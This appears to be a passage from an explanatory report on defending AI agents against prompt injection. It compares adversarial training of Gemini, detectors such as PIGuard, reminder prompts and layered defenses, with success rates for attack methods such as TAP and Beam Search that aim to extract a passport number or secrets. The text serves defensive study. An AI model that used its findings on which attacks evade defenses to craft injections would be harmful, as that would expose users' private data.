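Google's work on Gemini is the best evidence on defenses built into the model. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks from their automated methods, paired with safe responses. They then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts used tools that were not part of the training.

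New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 gave a less encouraging result. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each method's best attack text worked. The attacker was trying to obtain a passport number, and the training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
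| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training was very effective against Beam Search, which adds strings of random tokens, but much less effective against the other two methods, which write natural language. Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average, a real improvement, but Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it with only the old attacks. They also used the same three methods for training and testing, so a different type of attack might succeed more often.

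Improving a model in general doesn't reliably make it more secure either. Google has tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and models that were better at following instructions were occasionally easier to attack.

After a model update, it can be hard to tell whether a defense that developers added around the model does anything. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, already resisted nearly all static attacks with no defense. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, even the adapted attacks succeeded in only 7 of 389 scenarios on the undefended model. With PIGuard they succeeded in 3, but the agent's utility without attacks fell from 70.2% to 47.4%. A company that kept PIGuard after moving to this model would lose nearly a third of its completed tasks and gain very little security.

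A model update can also change which defense works better. On GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 28.0% of scenarios with PIGuard and 40.4% with the one-sentence reminder. On GPT-5.4-mini, they succeeded in 5.1% of scenarios (20) with PIGuard and 2.1% (8) with the reminder, and the agent completed far more tasks with the reminder. The difference between 20 and 8 scenarios is only suggestive, because Ma and colleagues report single runs and caution against relying on small differences.

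These two models are also far apart. Of these retests, only the one by Shi and colleagues tried the same added defense on consecutive versions of one model. In the calendar scenario, their warning about private information kept TAP's success rate low on Gemini 2.0 (10.8% of test conversations) and Gemini 2.5 (6.2%). The warning still worked after that update, at least against one attack method with one goal.

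### The case for imperfect layers

A defense that a determined attacker can break may still be worth having. Many attackers reuse old attack texts, and a detector that stops those leaves fewer attacks for the agent to resist. *The Attacker Moves Second* broke every detector it tested, but still describes detectors as useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Combining defenses can also help. In the calendar scenario, Shi and colleagues found that TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the training alone, 10.8% against the warning alone (on Gemini 2.0), and 6.2% against both together (on Gemini 2.5). Each rate is for the best single text that a search found, so luck may explain some of the gap between 10.8% and 6.2%.

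Deep and colleagues found a similar benefit when they combined all their defenses except the output filter. Attackers had eventually got past each of these defenses on its own and obtained secrets. Against the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks revealed fragments of the system prompt, and none revealed a secret.

How much a second defense adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Two defenses that each let through 30% of attacks will together let through 9% if they fail independently, but 30% if they miss the same attacks. An attacker who adapts to the whole system will look for text that gets past every defense, and in *The Attacker Moves Second* adaptive attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined. A second detector trained on similar data is therefore likely to add less than a limit on tool calls, which doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. Anthropic's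 auto mode, which reduced successful browser attacks to almost none in the company's own tests, combines both kinds of protection.

Adding layers of defense also makes more legitimate tasks fail. If each of three layers independently causes a tenth of them to fail, the agent completes only 73% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. A developer can reduce these failures by using a reminder for everything, if it works on the chosen model, and applying strict software limits only to the few actions that could do serious harm, such as paying a new recipient or deleting files.
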